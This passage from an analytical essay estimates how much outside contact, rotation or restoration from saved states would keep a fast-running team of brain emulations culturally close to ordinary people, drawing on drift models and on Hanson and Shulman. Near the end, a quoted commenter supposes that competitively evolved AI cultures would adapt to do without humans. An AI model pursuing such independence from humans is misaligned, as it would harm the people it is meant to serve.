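Suppose each member spends four hours of every experienced day learning from other people, through conversation, reading or listening, and gives an outsider's view a quarter of the weight of a colleague's. By the formula for converting contact into exposure, outsiders must then account for 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.25 × 0.82), or about 47%, of what members hear. That is nearly 1.9 hours per member per experienced day, or 37 hours for the team. The team lives through a hundred days in each calendar day, so it needs about 3,700 listener-hours of outside speech per calendar day.

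Outsiders speak at ordinary speed, so the team would have to listen to recordings played a hundred times faster. An hour of recorded speech would still take up an hour of a member's experienced time. If each outsider can speak for six hours a day, the team needs about 620 speakers if each recording goes to only one member, or about 30 if all twenty members listen to every recording.

Over a renewal period, the team would hear roughly 68,000 listener-hours of outside speech and make 3.6 outside adoptions, or about 19,000 hours per adoption. The ratio is so high because the adoption count covers only one question, while the hours cover everything that members learn from other people, including recipes, jokes and gossip. If members renew a thousand different traits in five years, the same hours produce 3,600 outside adoptions, at about 19 hours each.

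Organisers who care about only a few questions might manage with much less, because the requirement for each question depends on outsiders' share of the talk about it. If members spend ten minutes of their four hours on the protected questions, outsiders need to supply only 47% of those ten minutes, or about 156 listener-hours per calendar day. One or two people could provide that by speaking to the whole team. But people also learn what is acceptable from stories and from watching others, so ten minutes of explicit moral discussion may be a small part of what shapes their views. The requirement could therefore be anywhere from 156 to 3,700 listener-hours a day, or even outside that range, since the four hours and the quarter weight are guesses and nobody has measured how much listening produces one adoption.

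Addressing the whole team together takes fewer speakers, but it can reduce the variety of answers within the team, which the adoption count doesn't measure. The formula for F assumes that two members who copy outsiders copy different ones. If the team hears only one outsider on a question in each period, two members who both copy from outside copy the same answer. At 18% contact, F then settles at about 0.18 instead of 0.09. With ten different outsiders on each question, it settles at about 0.10, so varying the speakers avoids most of this loss.

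### Other speeds

The example uses a speed-up of 100, but Hanson expects emulations typically to run about a thousand times faster than people. In the table, only k differs from the example.

| Speed-up (k) | Renewal period | F after a calendar year without contact | One outside adoption every | Listener-hours per calendar day | Speakers, one to one | Speakers, whole team listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
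| 1 | 5 years | 0.01 | 17 months | 37 | 6 | less than 1 |
| 10 | 6 months | 0.10 | 7 weeks | 370 | 62 | 3 |
| 100 | 18 days | 0.64 | 5 days | 3,700 | 620 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 44 hours | 1.00 | 12 hours | 37,000 | 6,200 | 310 |

At a thousandfold speed-up, the team reaches an F of 0.64 after 37 days without contact, and after a year it has lost almost all of its original spread of opinion. A weekend without contact is longer than one renewal period.

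Employing the 310 people in the bottom row would be expensive but not absurd, since a large broadcaster employs more. The top row is more useful for research. A team at ordinary speed needs less than two hours of outside speech a day if its members listen together, so researchers could test the link between hours and adoptions on volunteers without waiting for emulations.

### The limit on dialogue

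More speakers and more money can add hours of contact, but they can't make a conversation faster. When an outsider takes ten seconds to reply, a member at k = 100 waits about 17 minutes, and a member at k = 1,000 waits nearly three hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, imagines a mind running at 10,000 times ordinary speed, for which a dropped teacup takes several hours to reach the carpet. Sandberg (2018) notes that communication is already at its physical speed limit, although its bandwidth will probably improve. Organisers can therefore expect to send the team more material in future, but not to get it there sooner.

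A member could fill the waits by talking to many people at once. While one outsider composes a reply, the member hears and answers dozens of others, and each outsider experiences a normal conversation. With 620 speakers, each member would have to follow about thirty. If outsiders listened to answers for as long as they spoke, the team would need twice as many of them.

Such conversations would be lopsided, because the member has a quarter of an hour to prepare an answer to each ten-second remark. In a post about emulation speeds on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the more important a negotiation or argument is, the more someone can gain by out-thinking the others with a faster mind. Outsiders who lost every debate would probably persuade the team of little, and some might adopt its views.

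Writers disagree about how much delay a shared culture can survive. Keith Henson, a writer on future technology, supposed that fast minds would split into separate cultures wherever they experienced a delay of more than about two seconds in conversation. For minds running a million times faster than ours, that would limit a culture to a sphere about 300 metres in radius. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson objects that integrated cultures existed when messages took weeks, and that many separate cultures exist now even though everyone can talk almost instantly.

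Hanson's history is encouraging for a team at k = 100. A three-week delay in the team's time is five hours on the calendar, so outsiders who answered within five hours would serve it about as well as a slow postal service. At k = 1,000 they would have to answer within half an hour. But the team would have only the letters, whereas a province that waited weeks for them could also learn from travellers, traders and neighbouring districts, and its people aged at the same rate as their correspondents. If an outsider answered once a day, a team member could exchange about eighteen messages with him before reconsidering the question at k = 100, but only one or two at k = 1,000.

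### Recordings and guests

Recordings would be the easiest way to supply the hours. The mainland barely changes during the year, so a recording made last month is still current, although the team has lived through eight years since then. If the members listen together, they need about 68,000 hours of recordings in a calendar year, which is roughly what eight round-the-clock talk radio stations broadcast. Members could also read. At ten hours a book, someone who read for the same 1.9 hours a day would finish nearly 7,000 books in a calendar year.

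But people can't question a recording, and they may give it less weight than a person who answers them. If the weight fell from a quarter to a tenth, outsiders would have to supply 69% of what members hear, and the team would need about 5,500 listener-hours a day. Recordings also don't cover problems that arise only at high speed, such as how long to wait for a person who takes a hundred days to reply.

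Guests could join the team if they were emulations too. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that minds of very different speeds could talk naturally if the slower one temporarily moved to faster hardware. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so adding five guests to a team of twenty would raise its computing bill by about a quarter. The guests would supply 20% of adoptions if members copied them as readily as colleagues. The guests' hardware would have to be nearby. According to Hanson, minds at a thousand times ordinary speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres of each other, which suggests a limit of about 150 kilometres at k = 100.

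The guests would drift as well. In a year of their own time they would reconsider about a fifth of their opinions, with the team as their main source. After five years, a guest might be no more useful than another member. A year-long stay would last less than four calendar days, so keeping five places filled would take 500 guests a year. Shorter stays would keep the guests closer to the mainland but leave the members less time to get to know them, and members probably give more weight to people they know.

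### Rotation and slowing down

Governments already worry that staff who live abroad will lose touch with home. U.S. law requires the Secretary of State to order Foreign Service members home on leave as soon as possible after three years of continuous service abroad. The purpose, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Home Leave* (2000), is regular "reorientation and re-exposure" in the United States. Under another provision, 5 USC 6305, staff earn up to one week of leave for every four months abroad. That is about 5.5% of their time, well short of 18%, though diplomats also read news from home and work with one another all day.

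The rule would fail if the team copied it. A member would be due for leave after three experienced years, or eleven calendar days. During nine weeks of leave at ordinary speed, the member's colleagues would live through seventeen years, and the member would return to them as a near stranger.

Rotation also uses up most of the speed-up. Let f be the share of a member's own time spent at ordinary speed. The member's average speed is then

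1 / [f + (1 − f)/k]

If members learn at the same rate at home and away, an 18% contact share means spending 18% of their experienced time away. Their average speed falls from 100 to about 5.3, and faster hardware would not help much because the average can never exceed 1/0.18, or about 5.6. Even a diplomat's 5.5% lowers the average to about 16. At 18%, the organisers would need a pool of about 460 people to keep twenty at work at full speed, with nearly all of the pool living in ordinary time at any moment.

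Slowing the whole team down only for conversations with outsiders would waste less. Those conversations take 1.9 hours of each experienced day, or 8%, so the team would average about 11 times ordinary speed. If members trusted outsiders as much as colleagues, 18% of the four hours would be enough, and the average would rise to about 25 times. The conversations would be natural on both sides. Members would have no long waits and no time to rehearse their answers, which might lead them to give outsiders more weight. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that emulations who often talk to humans would run at close to human speed. A team whose judgement must stay close to ordinary people's may have little use for a speed-up of 100.

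Replacing members permanently takes much less time. If a new person from the mainland replaced one member every five calendar days, 18% of the team would be new in each renewal period. This is exactly the migration that Wright modelled. The organisers would need about 72 recruits a year, and each would stay for about a hundred calendar days, or 28 years of their own time. A recruit also brings a complete set of opinions, so the organisers wouldn't have to decide in advance which questions to protect.

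The scheme works only if the team learns from its recruits before they adopt its culture. A newcomer has little standing among people who have worked together for decades, and may conform within months. Hanson predicts that firms in a competitive economy will copy whole teams and end or retire them together, rather than replace members with recruits, and that newly copied teams will quickly develop distinct cultures.

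### Saved copies

An emulation is a computer file, so organisers could save a member's state at the start and restore it later. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own time. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman proposed using saved states to keep values stable. The organisers would test one saved version thoroughly, then staff an institution with copies of it. After each copy had worked for a short time, they would replace it with a fresh copy of the same state, "preventing ideological drift".

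In the island model, restoring a member is equivalent to having them adopt outside answers to every question at once, from a mainland that stopped changing on the day of the save. Geneticists have studied something similar in plants and microbes whose seeds or spores lie dormant for many generations. *Population genetic models of dormancy* (Blath and Kurt, 2020) describes models that treat entering and leaving dormancy as migration between an active island and a dormant one. The dormant population, or seed bank, can buffer against chance, selection and a changing environment, according to *A new coalescent for seed-bank models* (2014).

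*Wright-Fisher diffusion and coalescent with a continuum of seed-banks* (2023) notes that a seed bank differs significantly from ordinary migration between two islands, because nothing reproduces on the dormant island. A seed leaves the bank when it germinates, whereas organisers can copy a saved member's file any number of times and still have it. The store of saved members never changes or runs out, so it behaves more like a mainland than a seed bank.

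If the organisers restored the whole team at once, they could let it run for about ten years of its own time before F between members reached 0.1. At k = 100, that means a restoration every 37 calendar days, with no outside contact in between. Frequent restoration also counters the other causes. By the end of each ten-year run, at 2% invention, the members would have invented only about 4% of their answers, and a norm that started with one member and had an advantage of 0.3 would typically have reached about 8% of the team.

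But restoration brings back the team's own starting point, including the F of 0.05 that comes from picking twenty people at random, so a team can have perfectly stable values that are still far from everyone else's. Shulman's version, which was meant to produce copies that could trust one another, would be much worse for this purpose. Copies of a single person would agree on everything, so on any question that divides the mainland, a team of them would leave out one side completely.

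Restored members also lose what they learned. Ten years of work would survive only in notes, and the notes would carry the old team's opinions to the new one. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a worker has learned what a job requires, but that state would include any drift that happened during the learning. Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind that keeps all their adaptations, so an organisation that relied on brief copies of one central mind would innovate less. He also doubts that a mind's values are stored separately from the rest of it, and thinks finding and removing differences in values could be expensive.

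Deleting a member's current copy and restoring an earlier one also raises the question of whether that person survives. Shulman compares being replaced by a copy from the previous night to waking up after a party and remembering nothing. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer took the opposite view. But ten years is much more to lose than a night, and a member who had made friends and changed his mind in that time might well refuse to be replaced.

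Saved copies might be more useful as guests. Organisers could scan ordinary people, run the copies at the team's speed for a year of experienced time, and then restart each one from its saved state. These guests would act much like the permanent outsiders of the voter model, so nineteen would be enough if the organisers always used the same people, and fewer would be enough if they chose from a larger set of saved copies. The members could keep their memories. The guests would lose their memories of the year each time, so they would have to agree to this beforehand, and members might find it strange to introduce themselves again to someone they had known for a year.

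### Whether the team should stay in step

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay, argues that an emulation of a person would normally care about the original, and that for some people the two could want almost exactly the same things. But its author expects the emulation to drift from the original unless somebody takes deliberate countermeasures. The emulation would have to keep studying the original just to understand her goals. If it ran 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane, the two would no longer want the same things, though the author thinks competent schemes could avoid this.

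Studying the original is a form of contact, and at k = 100 it has the same limits as any other. The emulation would age a century while the original aged a year, so it would wait a long time for each of her answers. Even if it stayed faithful to her, it would be in step with only one person, who might be very different from the average.

Hanson would set a looser standard. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he writes that we should accept changes in digital minds' values if they are roughly similar in style and degree to what humans would have gone through anyway, even if they come sooner, because human descendants were never going to share our values. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* he considers a world where a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates, and says its older minds could not be sure of a peaceful retirement.

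Hanson also thinks trying to prevent change could do harm. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he argued that faster change always creates more conflict between generations whose lives overlap, and he compared those who would stop values from changing to political totalitarians. Someone replied that this might be a fair answer to people who wanted heavy-handed control of emulations, but not to worries about AI systems that start without human values. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson fears that hostile humans might in effect enslave digital minds and stop them from forming their own cultures.

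His worry about control applies more to restoring people to an earlier state, which overrides whatever they have come to believe, than to guests and recordings, which influence members by persuasion and leave them free to disagree. Shulman acknowledges that restoration could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. An essay on the blog Cold Takes similarly argues that the founders of a community of digital people could keep control for a very long time by building in software that resets the community. Team members could reasonably ask for a say in when the organisers restore them, or for a rule requiring their consent each time.

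Hanson's standard would still not excuse most of the drift in the example. He has in mind large populations of digital minds competing with one another. Much of the team's drift comes from chance, which would not have moved billions of people in the same way. Change that came from good arguments, or from new circumstances that ordinary people would eventually face, would be easier to defend. But F doesn't distinguish these causes, and nobody can check the team's new views against what humanity will think in a hundred years.

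Hanson also has doubts about the mainland, because he believes modern cultures are drifting away from norms that would let them survive. He gives falling fertility as a sign of this. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that competition among AIs or emulations might produce better-adapted cultures, and he warns that laws tying them to human culture would prevent it. One commenter asked why anyone would want such cultures, since their obvious adaptation would be to do without humans. If Hanson is right about the mainland, contact would keep the team in step with a culture that is going wrong. That may be a reason to let some groups diverge and see what they come up with, but it is a weak reason for a team meant to advise the people alive now, who would have to live with its advice.
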